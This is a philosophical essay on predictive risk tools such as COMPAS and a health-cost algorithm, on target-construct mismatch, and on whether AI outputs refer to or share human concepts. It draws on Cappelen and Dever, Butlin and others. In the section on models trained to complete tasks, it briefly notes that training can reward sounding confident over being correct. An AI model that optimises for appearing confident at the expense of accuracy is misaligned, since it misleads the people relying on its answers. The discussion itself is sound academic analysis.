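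In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the algorithm's scores for Black and white patients with signs of how ill they were. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those who received extra help, and the researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the figure to 46.5 per cent. According to *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides about the study, the software reaches 70 million patients a year in the United States.

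The software predicted spending accurately, but spending depends on access to care as well as on illness. Two patients might have equally severe diabetes and kidney disease, but one sees a specialist every month and costs $10,000 a year, while the other can't get appointments and costs $6,000. An accurate spending forecast ranks the second patient lower, and a patient with equally poor access would have to be much sicker to reach $10,000. The study attributes the gap between Black and white patients to this kind of unequal access.

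This is stronger evidence of a mismatch than anything available for COMPAS, because the researchers had a separate measure of how ill the patients were, and no such measure exists for crimes that police never discovered. Choosing illness as the target would still assume that sicker patients benefit more from extra help. A very sick patient may gain little from it, so a model that predicted illness perfectly could still be a poor guide to who would benefit.

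Later work treats the health software as one instance of a general problem. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examined eight cases in which institutions use predictions about individuals to make decisions about them, and they list "target-construct mismatch" as a recurring fault of this approach. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) likewise traces many failures to the stage when designers decide what problem to solve and what to measure.

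### Labelling facts and judging violations

In all three cases, the designers recorded the wrong thing or could not record the right one. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that the problem remains even when a rule depends only on plain facts and people label those facts directly.

The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meals policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they used 2,000 photographs or short texts and had 20 people, recruited online, label every item in each of two conditions. In the factual condition, participants said whether each feature was present and did not see the rule. If a participant found any of the three features, the researchers counted the item as a violation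 for that participant. In the other condition, participants read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked out the features that justified their answer.

The factual labels produced more violations under all four codes, although the two methods should logically give the same result. On average, the share of participants whose answers amounted to a violation was higher by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. With 20 people per item, a 20-point gap means that four of them would find the prohibited feature in a photograph but not call it a violation.

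The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgements. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more often predicted violations where people saw none. The drop in accuracy was about as large as that from scrambling 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data.

The researchers also tested whether the gap arose because people who had read the rule knew more about the situation. A neckline, for example, may look more revealing when one imagines it in an office. They told another group of participants what the features were for, such as that the clothes should be suitable for an office or school, but did not show them the rule. The gap remained. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could do harm. Saying that a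 dog breaks the rule, rather than just that it is large, could lead to someone losing their home.

Balagopalan and colleagues connect this with courts that use factual predictions about reoffending to decide on bail and sentences, but the connection is looser than it looks. COMPAS learned from later events in people's records, not from labels people gave to photographs, and a forecast of an arrest isn't a judgement that anyone has broken a rule. The participants were also online workers applying invented codes, and judges might behave differently. The study does bear on whether "high risk" is a thick concept. If calling a defendant high risk is partly a judgement about what the court may do to him, judges may want more evidence before they say it than they would for a purely factual forecast. A model trained on the facts alone would then label defendants high risk more readily than judges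 do, even if every fact was correct.

### The case for proxies

Developers can reasonably reply that they have to predict something. Arrests are dated and recorded in a database, so anyone with access to the records can check whether the predictions came true. Nobody can do that with "dangerousness". A proxy may also rank people roughly correctly even if its absolute figures are wrong.

FOTRES (Forensic Operationalized Therapy/Risk Evaluation System), a tool used in Switzerland and Germany, has no target of this kind. It estimates the risk that an offender will commit one particular kind of offence, such as homicide. An assessor rates a long list of characteristics, including a "desire to control", from 0 to 4, and the software turns the ratings into a category between "very low" and "very high". In *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2022) compares it with COMPAS.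 Nobody can test the calibration of FOTRES, because it gives no probability and sets no period within which the offence should happen.

Researchers could still treat everyone above some category as predicted to reoffend and count how many did. Räz found only one study of whether FOTRES predicts accurately. It covered 109 men from a single Swiss prison, and several of its authors had helped develop FOTRES. It also tested an earlier version of the tool and did not assess predictions for specific offences. Independent groups have tested COMPAS in several regions, and its scores are calibrated. Räz thinks COMPAS has severe shortcomings and doesn't recommend it, but he finds the evidence for FOTRES weaker. A judge worried about murder would probably rather have an estimate of the risk of homicide than of any new arrest, but Räz's evidence gives little reason to believe such an estimate from FOTRES.

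Proxies do sometimes rank people well. If police caught the same share of offenders everywhere, arrest scores would underestimate offending but still put everybody in the right order. In the Northside example, the scores rank people correctly within each district and make mistakes only when comparing people from different districts, so a court could use them to choose which Northside defendants to supervise. The health software may also have ranked patients with similar access to care reasonably well. Developers who defend a proxy because it ranks people well therefore need evidence that the link between proxy and construct is similar for everyone they compare, and the training records can't provide it.

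Another weakness of checking predictions against records is that the prediction can influence the outcome. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, in *Making a Murderer*, argue that risk tools help shape the behaviour they are meant to predict. Suppose a judge jails a man before trial because of a high score, he loses his job, and after his release he is arrested for stealing to pay the rent. The arrest counts as a correct prediction, although he might never have stolen if the score had been low. Ideally, they argue, a tool would base its predictions only on causes of crime that don't depend on the prediction itself. This is hard with ordinary court records, which show what happened after the judge's decision but not what would have happened after a different one.

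Even where the checks work, they support only claims about the proxy, such as how many people in the top band are arrested again. A judge who sees "high risk" printed on the sheet may draw conclusions about danger that nobody has checked.

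## The argument that training fixes what a model's output refers to

According to Cappelen and Dever, how people trained a model determines what its output refers to. Suppose a model learned from arrests, and a judge takes its score as a forecast of new crimes. The judge may be misreading an accurate score, or reading it correctly and trusting a score that is wrong, depending on whether the score refers to arrests or new crimes.

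They think the question matters in practice because anyone who lets AI influence decisions about people assumes that it can track features of the world that people care about, such as creditworthiness or recidivism. Shared concepts would help justify this reliance. Alfred, a sceptic they invent for a dialogue, doubts that philosophers have anything to contribute. An engineer can make a model more accurate without a theory of meaning, but only once somebody has decided what it should be accurate about.

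### From names to credit scores

The argument starts with the bank telling Lucie that SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. Both take the number to be about her creditworthiness, so it can be right or wrong about her. The network's arithmetic alone can't explain why the number is about her creditworthiness, and the programmers' wishes don't seem to be enough either. If they had loaded film ratings by mistake, the output would not have been a credit score, even if they wanted it to be one. Cappelen and Dever look for the explanation in the network's history and surroundings, which makes them externalists.

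The argument builds on Saul Kripke's account of names. Parents name a baby, and people who meet the child pick up the name and pass it on. Someone who learns the name much later, perhaps after centuries, can use it to refer to that person while knowing almost nothing about them. The naming fixes who the name refers to, and each new speaker preserves that reference by intending to use the name for the same person as the speakers they learned it from. Kripke treats words for kinds of thing, such as "water", in much the same way, so the account can also apply to a phrase like "high risk", which isn't a name.

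But this account of reference, as it stands, doesn't fit SmartCredit. Nobody pointed to a risky borrower and announced that low scores would stand for people like that. The network did not learn its output from an earlier speaker, and it presumably has no intention to refer to anything. A designer did choose the words "high risk" for the top COMPAS scores, which looks a little like a naming. But the designer could have put the same words beside a number that tracked shoe size, so the choice of words does not determine what the number is about.

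Cappelen and Dever think externalism's defenders built it around human speakers and mistook some human peculiarities for requirements, so they don't conclude that it fails for machines. They propose asking what the naming and the intentions do for people, then looking for something that does the same in a machine. For people, the naming connects later uses of a word to a thing in the world. If another process can make that connection, the ceremony and the intention are just the human way of making it.

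It is hard to decide how much human detail a theory of reference can leave out. A factory adjusts a thermometer until its readings match known temperatures, which looks a lot like training. The more the theory leaves out, the harder it is to deny that the thermometer refers to heat. Some philosophers would accept that. Others would object that the theory now describes any properly calibrated instrument rather than reference.

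### Training as the anchor

Cappelen and Dever propose that training fixes what a model's output refers to, much as naming fixes what a word refers to. A causal path leads from the creditworthiness of past borrowers, through the scores that assessors gave them, to SmartCredit's number for Lucie. On this proposal, the number refers to the property that the programmers trained the network against, even though the network never intended to refer to it. Copying the network onto another computer would presumably preserve the reference, much as passing on a name does.

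The theory explains why the same network, trained on other files, could have produced numbers about political affiliation. It also explains how an output can be wrong. Suppose Lucie would repay any loan on time. If her score of 550 refers to creditworthiness, it is wrong about her. It could never be wrong if it referred to whatever mixture of Twitter followers and other facts had produced it, because she has that mixture.

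However, the network was trained only on numbers that assessors had written down, and nothing in that training explains why 550 is about creditworthiness and not about what an assessor would have said. Cappelen and Dever's harder cases challenge this point.

### Wrong labels and invented borrowers

Two versions of the theory differ on what the output refers to when some of the labels in the training files are wrong. On one version, it refers to the property the labellers meant to mark, and on the other, to the property the labels actually marked.

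A few labelling errors make little difference. If a clerk swaps the labels on 20 files out of 10,000, risky borrowers still mostly carry the label "high risk", and the two versions give nearly the same answer. But if a software fault reverses every label before training, the network will output "high risk" for the most reliable applicants. If the intended labels determine what that output refers to, it still refers to high risk and is wrong about almost everyone. If the actual labels do, it refers to low risk and is usually right, but the bank takes it to mean the opposite.

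Both answers have some support. A bank that discovered the fault would probably keep the network and swap the two words on the screen, as if the network had worked properly and the bank had misread its output. Yet a reliable applicant who had lost a house because of the fault would say that the system had wrongly classed her as high risk. It is also unclear how many of the files the fault must affect before the second answer applies. If half the labels are reversed at random, the network can learn nothing from them.

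The borrowers may also be invented. A bank with few defaults on record might ask experts to write a thousand fictional files and label each one. No real default caused any of these labels, so a theory that requires causal contact with risky borrowers would imply that the output refers to nothing. That is hard to believe if the network goes on to sort real applicants well. The natural explanation is that the experts already knew what "high risk" meant and passed its reference on through the labels. This favours the version based on intended labels, but it also brings human intentions back into the theory, now those of the people who prepared the files.

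### How the training penalises errors

Training also needs a scoring rule, a formula for how heavily to penalise each error, and Cappelen and Dever argue that the choice of rule can affect what an output refers to. They compare two common rules. Take an applicant who really is high risk, and let *p* be the chance of this that the network gave. Counting the error on both possible answers, "high risk" and "not high risk", the penalties are:

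Brier penalty = (1 − p)² + (1 − p)² = 2(1 − p)²

Log-loss penalty = −log₁₀ p

At a predicted chance of 0.01, the Brier penalty is 2 × 0.99² = 1.9602 and the log-loss penalty is 2. If the prediction worsens to 0.001, the Brier penalty rises only to 2 × 0.999² = 1.9960, while the log-loss penalty rises to 3. The Brier penalty can never exceed 2, so making a very bad prediction even worse barely increases it, whereas the log-loss penalty has no upper limit.

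This could change the finished network. Suppose, for example, that ten applicants are all truly high risk, nine of them ordinary cases and one very unusual. Training can produce either of two rules that do equally well on low-risk applicants.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance given to each of the nine ordinary applicants | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance given to the unusual applicant | 0.001 | 0.6 |
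| Total Brier penalty | 2.18 | 3.20 |
| Total log-loss penalty | 3.41 | 2.22 |

Programmers who use the Brier penalty will get rule A, which is confident about the ordinary cases and almost rules out the unusual one. Programmers who use log loss on the same files will get rule B. Cappelen and Dever reason that if training fixes reference, and the scoring rule is part of training, then the two networks may refer to different properties. Rule A's property would leave out people like the unusual applicant.

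The networks' different behaviour may not show that they refer to different things. Both penalties are lowest on average when the predicted chances equal the true ones, so with enough data and a flexible enough network, the two rules should lead to the same predictions. The predictions differ only when a network fails to learn the true chances, and that would normally count as error. Burge's patient applied "arthritis" to a condition in his thigh and still meant arthritis. Someone who thinks the labels fix reference can likewise say that both networks refer to high risk and that the one trained with rule A is bad at recognising an unusual kind of it. The example persuades only those who already think that reference depends partly on what the finished network responds to.

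### Ties and the interpreter's knowledge

Even correct labels may fit more than one property. Suppose, in a case adapted from Cappelen and Dever, that everyone labelled "high risk" in the files had speculated in bitcoin and nobody else had. A network that responded to bitcoin speculation would get the same penalties in training as one that responded to credit risk. The wolf classifier that relied on snow had the same problem, because snow and wolves appeared together in its training data.

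To choose between such candidates, Cappelen and Dever adapt an idea from Timothy Williamson, who proposed interpreting people so that, as far as possible, what they think counts as knowledge. Cappelen and Dever consider the interpreter's knowledge instead, which avoids assuming that a network knows anything. On their view, the best account of what an output refers to is one that lets people gain the most knowledge from reading the outputs.

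For a bank, the principle seems to imply that the network's outputs are about credit risk, as long as they are usually right about it. The bank could then gain useful knowledge from thousands of outputs. But suppose bitcoin speculators later start repaying their loans as reliably as everyone else. Beliefs about credit risk based on the outputs would often be false, while beliefs about bitcoin would still be true. The principle would then seem to imply that the outputs are about bitcoin, which nobody at the bank wanted to know about.

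This would excuse too much, because the bank would lose its grounds for complaint if a model that fails at its intended task can count as succeeding at another. Both properties fit the training history equally well, so it wouldn't help Cappelen and Dever to reply that the history limits the candidates and the interpreter's knowledge only chooses among them. They could also give more weight to knowledge that matters to the bank, but then the same output might refer to one thing for the bank and another for a bitcoin exchange that bought the same network.

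### A model trained on arrests

Applying the theory to a "risk" model trained on arrests is an inference, and Cappelen and Dever might disagree with parts of it. In the earlier invented example, the Southside defendant scores 7.5 per cent although his chance of committing a new crime is 30 per cent.

| What fixes the reference | What the score is about | Is 7.5 per cent right? |
|---|---|---|
| The labels as given | A recorded arrest | Yes |
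| The labels as intended, if the designers meant to mark crimes | A new crime | No, the chance is 30 per cent |
| The labels as intended, if the designers meant to mark dangerousness | How dangerous he is | Nobody can tell from the records |
| The interpreter's knowledge | Probably a recorded arrest | Yes |

The versions also differ on what has gone wrong and how to fix it. If the score is about arrests, the model is accurate, and a judge who takes the score to be about crime has misread it. The remedy is to print "chance of a new arrest" on the sheet. If the score is about crime, the judge has read it correctly and the model has underestimated the chance by a factor of four. The designers would then need other data, because new wording would not correct the score.

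Asking the designers what they meant may not settle what a model's output refers to, because they may have meant several things or never chosen between them. COMPAS's own documents differ on whether the target is a new offence or a new arrest. A statistician who fitted the weights might have been thinking of arrests, and a manager who named the product might have been thinking of danger.

The last row of the table is less certain than it looks. A judge who knows that the scores are about arrests can learn something true from each one, but a judge who doesn't know this will believe something false about the Southside defendant whichever property the score refers to. If the principle is about the knowledge that actual judges gain, it gives little guidance in the second judge's case. If it is about what judges would learn by interpreting the score correctly, it favours arrests, but only by assuming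 a better-informed judge.

The theory is therefore less useful for COMPAS than for SmartCredit. It can explain why a recidivism score isn't about something unrelated, such as film taste. But the question that matters to a defendant is whether the score is about arrests, crimes or danger, and the answer depends on the version of the theory.

### Outputs as evidence without content

One way to avoid these choices is to deny that outputs refer to anything. On the rival view that Cappelen and Dever call "No-Content-Just-Evidence", a model's output is useful as evidence but isn't a statement, just as smoke is evidence of fire. A judge, for example, might rely only on how often people with high scores are arrested again.

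Cappelen and Dever reply with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong. Changing a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier label a bus as an ostrich. The label is not good evidence of an ostrich, but the natural description is still that the classifier has wrongly identified the bus as one. Mere evidence can be unreliable but not false, so the classifier can be wrong in this way only if its output was about ostriches.

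They don't regard this reply as conclusive, and the other side has an answer. When burnt toast sets off a smoke detector, people call it a false alarm, though few would say the detector has a concept of fire. The alarm is false because the manufacturer built the detector to detect fires and there was no fire. Calling the classifier "wrong" may likewise mean only that it failed to do what it was built to do. The defender of evidence can also treat the Southside score as good evidence about arrests and poor evidence about crime, without deciding which of them it refers to.

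Accepting the evidence-only view means giving up the claim that the judge and the tool share a concept of risk. The judge would have the concept, and the tool would supply evidence that bears on it. Anyone who wants to claim more has to defend the starting point of Cappelen and Dever's argument, which is that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human speech and writing. Nikhil Mahant, reviewing their book in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, identifies this as the essential premise. An opponent can accept that the contents seem the same but deny that they are. Mahant also describes several of the book's contributions as high-level observations about how a theory of AI content should proceed, which fits the number of choices the book leaves open in the arrest case.

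### Whether language models' words refer

The anchoring proposal is harder to apply to language models. A language model's basic training teaches it to predict the next word of a text, so a simple version of the proposal would imply that its outputs are about words, not borrowers or offenders. To explain how "high risk" in its output refers to a property of people, a theory needs to include the history of the words.

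Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply a version of externalism close to Kripke's to language models. They quote Cappelen and Dever's complaint about the "crippling anthropocentric biases" of standard externalist theories, but think those theories may fit language models well enough without revision. In their main example, ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student called Luke sends the same sentence as a text message. Luke has said something false about Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved this, but the ants have not said anything.

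Luke's knowledge can't explain the difference. He had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article that contained the same mistake, so the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. He still refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen then imagine a language model that learns from the same article and produces the same false sentence. A sceptic may object that the model received only strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that people had used those strings to refer to things, and that this history can fix what a word refers to even for a user who has no access to it.

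The argument then depends on whether a language model belongs to the community in the relevant sense. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled this, but they count current models' ordinary use of language as some evidence that it does, and they find the usual objections weak. For example, a speaker may need to be able to infer "this is a tree" from "this is an elm", but a language model is well placed to learn connections between words, more than anything else. They report that Butlin instead held that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for language models as such.

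A model's words may refer to things even if the model doesn't belong to a linguistic community. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that generated words can refer derivatively, through a causal chain that leads back to the model's training text. They begin with very simple models that choose each word according to the words just before it. A model of this kind that works with sequences of a thousand words will mostly copy passages from its sources, and the copies mean what the originals meant, as a photocopy does. The case is less obvious for a model that picks single words at random in proportion to their frequency, but they argue that when it produces "Shakespeare", the word still refers to the playwright because it derives from text in which people wrote his name.

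The argument works less well when a model makes up a new name for a new thing, because the name has no earlier use to inherit its reference from. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. One solution is to credit the model with beliefs, desires and intentions, which some philosophers would do for any system whose behaviour such attitudes explain well.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject reference of either kind. They argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. They defend the first premise largely by appealing to ambiguity. In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment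 and naturally takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false, because she meant the animal.

The history of the word can't settle such a case, since English speakers have used "bat" for both things. Relying on other speakers helps only when Sita is repeating what somebody else said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. They argue that sounds and marks have no meaning by themselves, and that speakers' intentions are needed to determine which conventions apply on a given occasion. For example, "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English.

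Sita's case shows that an intention can override what everyone else would naturally understand, but it leaves open whether something else could fix the meaning when there is no intention. If a model writes three paragraphs about caves and then mentions a bat, one could say the surrounding text makes "bat" refer to the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably answer that this explains how readers interpret the word but doesn't settle what it means. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a good interpretation is ever enough to fix a word's meaning, which also divides Cappelen and Dever from the evidence-only view.

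Hattiangadi and Schoubye also give the example of Malik, who is five years old and 130 centimetres tall. "Malik is quite tall" is true if Sita is comparing him with other boys of his age and false if she is comparing him with people in general. On their account, her intention decides which comparison applies. "High risk" needs a comparison too. For COMPAS, people supplied it by choosing a reference group and the cut-offs for each label. If a language model drafts a presentence report and calls a defendant "high risk" without naming an offence or a comparison group, then on their view there is no fact about what it has said. They accept that readers can still get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from such outputs. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are wrong about meaning in general, a judge should be wary of the sentence, because two readers could assume different comparisons.

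Their second premise is also in dispute. Cappelen and Dever now go further than they did in their book. According to a footnote in *AI Survival Stories*, a set of replies to critics, they argue that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems, including current language models, have full-blown cognition. If they are right, a language model might have the intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require. The argument would not show that COMPAS has them, because COMPAS is a weighted sum.

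Others look for reference without intentions. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a paper on how language models track truth, cites *Reference without intentions in large language models* and F. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (2026). Teleosemantics explains what a state represents by its function, which is roughly what evolution or learning selected it to do. Word embeddings are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. The approach resembles Cappelen and Dever's, since training is a kind of selection, and it faces the same difficulty. Training selects a language model's numbers for predicting text, so a teleosemantic theory has to explain how the numbers for "risk" come to represent anything about offenders and not just the words that tend to follow.

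## Whether sharing a concept takes more than referring to the same thing

Even if a model's "high risk" refers to the same property as the judge's, the two may not share a concept, because sharing might also require beliefs, feelings or a kind of life that the model lacks. Butlin argues that sharing a concept requires very little of this. On his account, a machine can share a human concept if its own concept has the same reference and it takes for granted that the public word is about the same thing. Its conception can be very different from a person's. In his example, a medical triage chatbot asks patients about their symptoms and recommends what to do next. It could have plenty of information about the causes and treatment of headaches without ever having had one.

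### What a machine needs before it can share a concept

A machine must have concepts before it can share anyone else's, and Butlin sets two conditions for having them. One is that some part of the machine must have the function of carrying information about the thing represented, where a part's function depends on the purpose of the whole machine. For example, a triage chatbot is meant to get people the right treatment. It can't do this without keeping track of their rashes, so the part that keeps track of them represents rashes.

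In 2021 Butlin denied that the language model GPT-3 met this condition. Its developers had trained it only to predict the next word of a text, so it needed information about the word "rash" but not about skin. GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent of the questions in a trivia test correctly, but Butlin attributed this to a correlation between likely sequences of words and facts. GPT-3 could name Richard I as the king before John because sentences that put the two names in that order are common, and it would probably repeat common mistakes for the same reason. Only the purpose for which a thing was made or modified counts, so later using GPT-3 for practical tasks does not make it meet the condition, just as using a dictionary to prop a door open does not make it a doorstop.

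The other condition is that the machine can recombine what it represents. An animal that can think "this fruit is green" and "this bug is blue" should also be able to think "this fruit is blue". Elisabeth Camp distinguishes two versions of this condition. The weak version requires only that the animal can form the new thought when it sees a blue fruit, while the stronger version requires that it can do so without seeing one. A chatbot that guesses that a patient has shingles and asks questions to check would meet the stronger version.

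COMPAS, which Butlin does not discuss, meets more of these conditions than one might expect. Northpointe built it to predict new offences, so it has a purpose outside language. It also meets the weak version of Camp's condition, since it can score any combination of age and criminal history that a clerk enters. It fails the stronger version because it assesses someone's risk only when it receives a file. GPT-3, by contrast, handles language fluently but has no purpose outside it, on Butlin's account.

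### How language passes concepts on

Butlin describes three ways in which people get concepts from one another through language, and he thinks all three would work for a chatbot.

People often defer to experts. Burge's patient had the concept of arthritis even though he misapplied it, because he was ready to let his doctor correct him. For Butlin, a machine defers if it tends to change its use of a word when it learns that experts use the word differently. Suppose a chatbot calls a marker drawing on a patient's skin a tattoo. The patient says it isn't one, and the chatbot stops using the word for such marks.

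COMPAS has no such tendency. Even if a criminologist explains to the court why a score is misleading, COMPAS will give the next defendant with the same record the same score. SmartCredit is a harder case, because training adjusted its weights to match human assessors' judgments, which resembles accepting correction. But Butlin's account is about concepts that go with words, and SmartCredit had no word for what the assessors were judging.

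A language model usually accepts a correction for the rest of a conversation, and its developers can make the change last by training it further. Whether this counts as deference depends on what deference requires. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that Kripke required an intention to borrow a word's reference from other speakers, whereas for Butlin a disposition to accept correction is enough.

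People could also defer to AI systems. Cappelen and Dever suggest that if experts can fix what a word means for everyone else, an AI system could be one of the experts. If judges came to treat COMPAS as the final authority on who is high risk, they might share a concept with it because they had adopted its concept. COMPAS could then hardly be wrong about who is high risk, so a defendant would have trouble challenging his score. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's warnings about the scores show that it doesn't treat COMPAS this way.

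Laura and François Schroeter think that people share a concept by sharing a word. People normally take it as obvious that others use a word for the same thing they do, and this habit connects their concepts in a single tradition with one reference. Butlin got a concept of prairie-style architecture just by learning that there was a style with that name. With COMPAS, only the judge makes this kind of connection. He reads "high risk" on the sheet and assumes it refers to the same thing as when he uses the phrase, but nothing in the weighted sum connects the score with anybody's use of it.

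A term such as "risk" can appear in both a language model's input and its output, and the model normally doesn't check that the two uses match. Butlin's supporters could count this as taking for granted that both uses refer to the same thing. A sceptic could answer that only something capable of doubt can take anything for granted. That answer is less convincing if the model sometimes asks which sense of "risk" the user means.

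Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan hold a third view, that a concept refers to what the thinker uses it to keep track of. People keep track of many things by listening to others. If I can tell that a curlew is nearby only because a friend mentions it, my concept gets its reference from my friend's word. COMPAS also keeps track of the world through other people, because police officers and clerks wrote the records it uses. But they recorded arrests, not who was high risk, so on this view COMPAS has at best a concept of a recorded arrest.

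*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) makes a similar argument about language models. A chain of testimony lets people think about enriched uranium without having been near any, and the paper treats a model trained on human writing as one more link in that chain.

Some philosophers doubt that a chain of earlier uses is enough. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues against Mandelkern and Linzen that a word's history does not generally ground its reference. History may explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than another liquid that looks the same, without explaining why the word refers to anything at all. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise finds that externalism leaves something underdescribed, even if inherited history connects a model's words with earlier human uses. Butlin's demand for a purpose outside language is one way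 to fill the gap.

### Models trained to complete tasks

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers now usually train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the training favours the kind of answer they prefer. Other training rewards a model for completing a task, such as repairing a program so that it passes its tests. Butlin was writing about GPT-3, so any conclusion about what his criterion implies for these models is an inference.

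Further training modifies a model, so the purpose of that training counts. A model trained to repair programs has a purpose beyond producing likely text, because the repaired program has to work. By Butlin's reasoning, the model probably represents features of programs and not just the words for them. A model trained to give patients sound advice would resemble his triage chatbot. Coelho Mollo and Millière also conclude that some models tuned with human feedback have the relations to the world that reference requires, although they don't claim that these models understand anything.

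This would not give every such model every human concept. If a probation officer asks a model to draft a presentence report, but no one trained it with offenders in mind, the task may not be part of its purpose, just as holding a door open is not part of a dictionary's purpose. Developers could reply that they train general models to be accurate about whatever users ask, including offenders. But developers can reward something other than what they intend. If raters prefer confident answers to correct ones, the training will produce a model that is good at sounding confident. Butlin's definition requires the intended purpose to have shaped the finished product, and here accuracy would have shaped the model only partly. His premises therefore support the conclusion that some current models have concepts of things in the world, but which concepts they have depends on how developers trained them.

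### The inferences a concept licenses

Robert Brandom is a well-known defender of the view that concepts consist partly in the inferences they license. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" at red things. On this view it still lacks the concept of red, because it doesn't conclude that the thing is coloured or that it isn't green. The same reasoning counts against COMPAS:

1. To have a concept, a thinker must grasp some of what follows from applying it and some of what would justify applying it.
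2. A judge who calls a defendant high risk concludes, for example, that he needs closer supervision, and would take it back if the criminal record turned out to be somebody else's.
3. COMPAS draws no conclusions from its scores.
4. COMPAS therefore lacks the judge's concept, even if its scores refer to the same property.

Language models are much better placed to share concepts with people. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defend the related view that a concept gets its meaning from its role among a thinker's other internal states, and they think language models probably capture important aspects of meaning in this sense. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), their view is that people don't learn concepts such as justice, prime number or quark directly from perception, and that a model can learn the relations that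 give these words their meaning from text. Risk, at least in the sense of probability, seems to be another such concept.

But such relations usually can't fix what a concept is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 some colour words with the numerical codes computers use for those colours. GPT-3 then did well at producing the codes for other colour words, which suggests that it had arranged the words much as the colours are arranged. But matching arrangements are easy to find. For example, "low, medium, high" fits temperature and height as well as risk. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a possible exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely in how they connect with other words.

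The best reply to the inferential argument is that people who share a concept can reject each other's inferences, even central ones. *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism* (Sawyer 2003) discusses another of Burge's examples, in which a man who speaks good English and can reliably pick out sofas begins to suspect that they are works of art or religious objects, not furniture for sitting on. He suggests reasonable ways to test this. His theory is false, but it is about sofas, since otherwise the tests would have no bearing on it. So he has the concept of a sofa even though he doesn't accept the inference from "this is a sofa" to "this is for sitting on".

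If every inference mattered, a judge who sends high-risk defendants to prison and another who sends them for treatment would have different concepts of risk, and they couldn't disagree about who is high risk. Brandom's supporters can answer that a thinker needs some of the usual inferences but no particular one. On this view, the man with the theory about sofas can share other people's concept of a sofa because he still accepts most of what they say about sofas. His case doesn't support the claim that COMPAS has the concept of risk, since COMPAS makes no inferences from "high risk". It gives stronger support to the same claim about a language model that makes most of the usual inferences and a few strange ones.

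### Ways of life

Cappelen and Dever consider an argument that machines can't have human concepts. The argument is that a creature's concepts depend partly on what it can perceive and do, and machines perceive and do different things from people. One might add that only a creature with something to lose can understand risk. A model has nothing to lose, whereas a judge has been frightened and has probably lost people or things he cared about.

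Their reply uses Andy Clark and David Chalmers's idea of the extended mind, in which a notebook somebody constantly relies on can be part of that person's mind. If an AI system can be part of a mind too, using one changes what people can perceive and do, and therefore which concepts they can acquire. This may be right, but it shows how people could gain new concepts without showing that a separate machine has the concepts people have. A score sheet is also a poor example of an extended mind. Clark and Chalmers's notebook is always in use and easy to consult, and its owner trusts it automatically and consciously endorsed its contents in the past. Even a judge who trusts a COMPAS score automatically has not previously endorsed its contents.

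Butlin replies more directly that people with very different bodies and senses understand one another. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, became an author, and it is far from clear that she couldn't understand "red". The athlete Zion Clark was born without legs and can certainly understand a sentence about kicking a penalty. Some philosophers believe in phenomenal concepts, which only people who have had a certain experience can possess. Butlin thinks that even if they are right about red, someone who had never seen the colour could have another concept of it that was good enough to understand the word.

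Keller and Clark shared most of human life with other people, though, and a chatbot does not. Butlin grants that a chatbot's conceptions may differ from ours more than theirs do, but thinks that common reference and a large overlap in conception would still be enough for it to share our concepts. With risk, it is hard to say what the experience of loss adds. People needn't be in danger themselves to think about risk, since they worry that a bridge will collapse after they are dead. But they know what it is to lose something, and this may help them tell which outcomes are bad enough to count. If so, people have to choose the outcomes for a machine without that experience, as the designers of COMPAS did.

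### The evaluative point of a thick concept

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts thick concepts such as courageous and cruel, which describe as well as evaluate, with thin ones such as right and bad. One theory is that a thick concept is just a description with an attitude attached, so that the description alone settles what it applies to. John McDowell argued against this theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* sets out his argument with the word "chaste":

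1. If the theory is true, an outsider with no grasp of why people value chastity could learn which new cases they would call chaste.
2. No such outsider could learn this.
3. The theory is therefore false.

An outsider need not share the insiders' value, but Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase "thick concept", thought that an anthropologist must at least "grasp imaginatively" what the insiders see in it.

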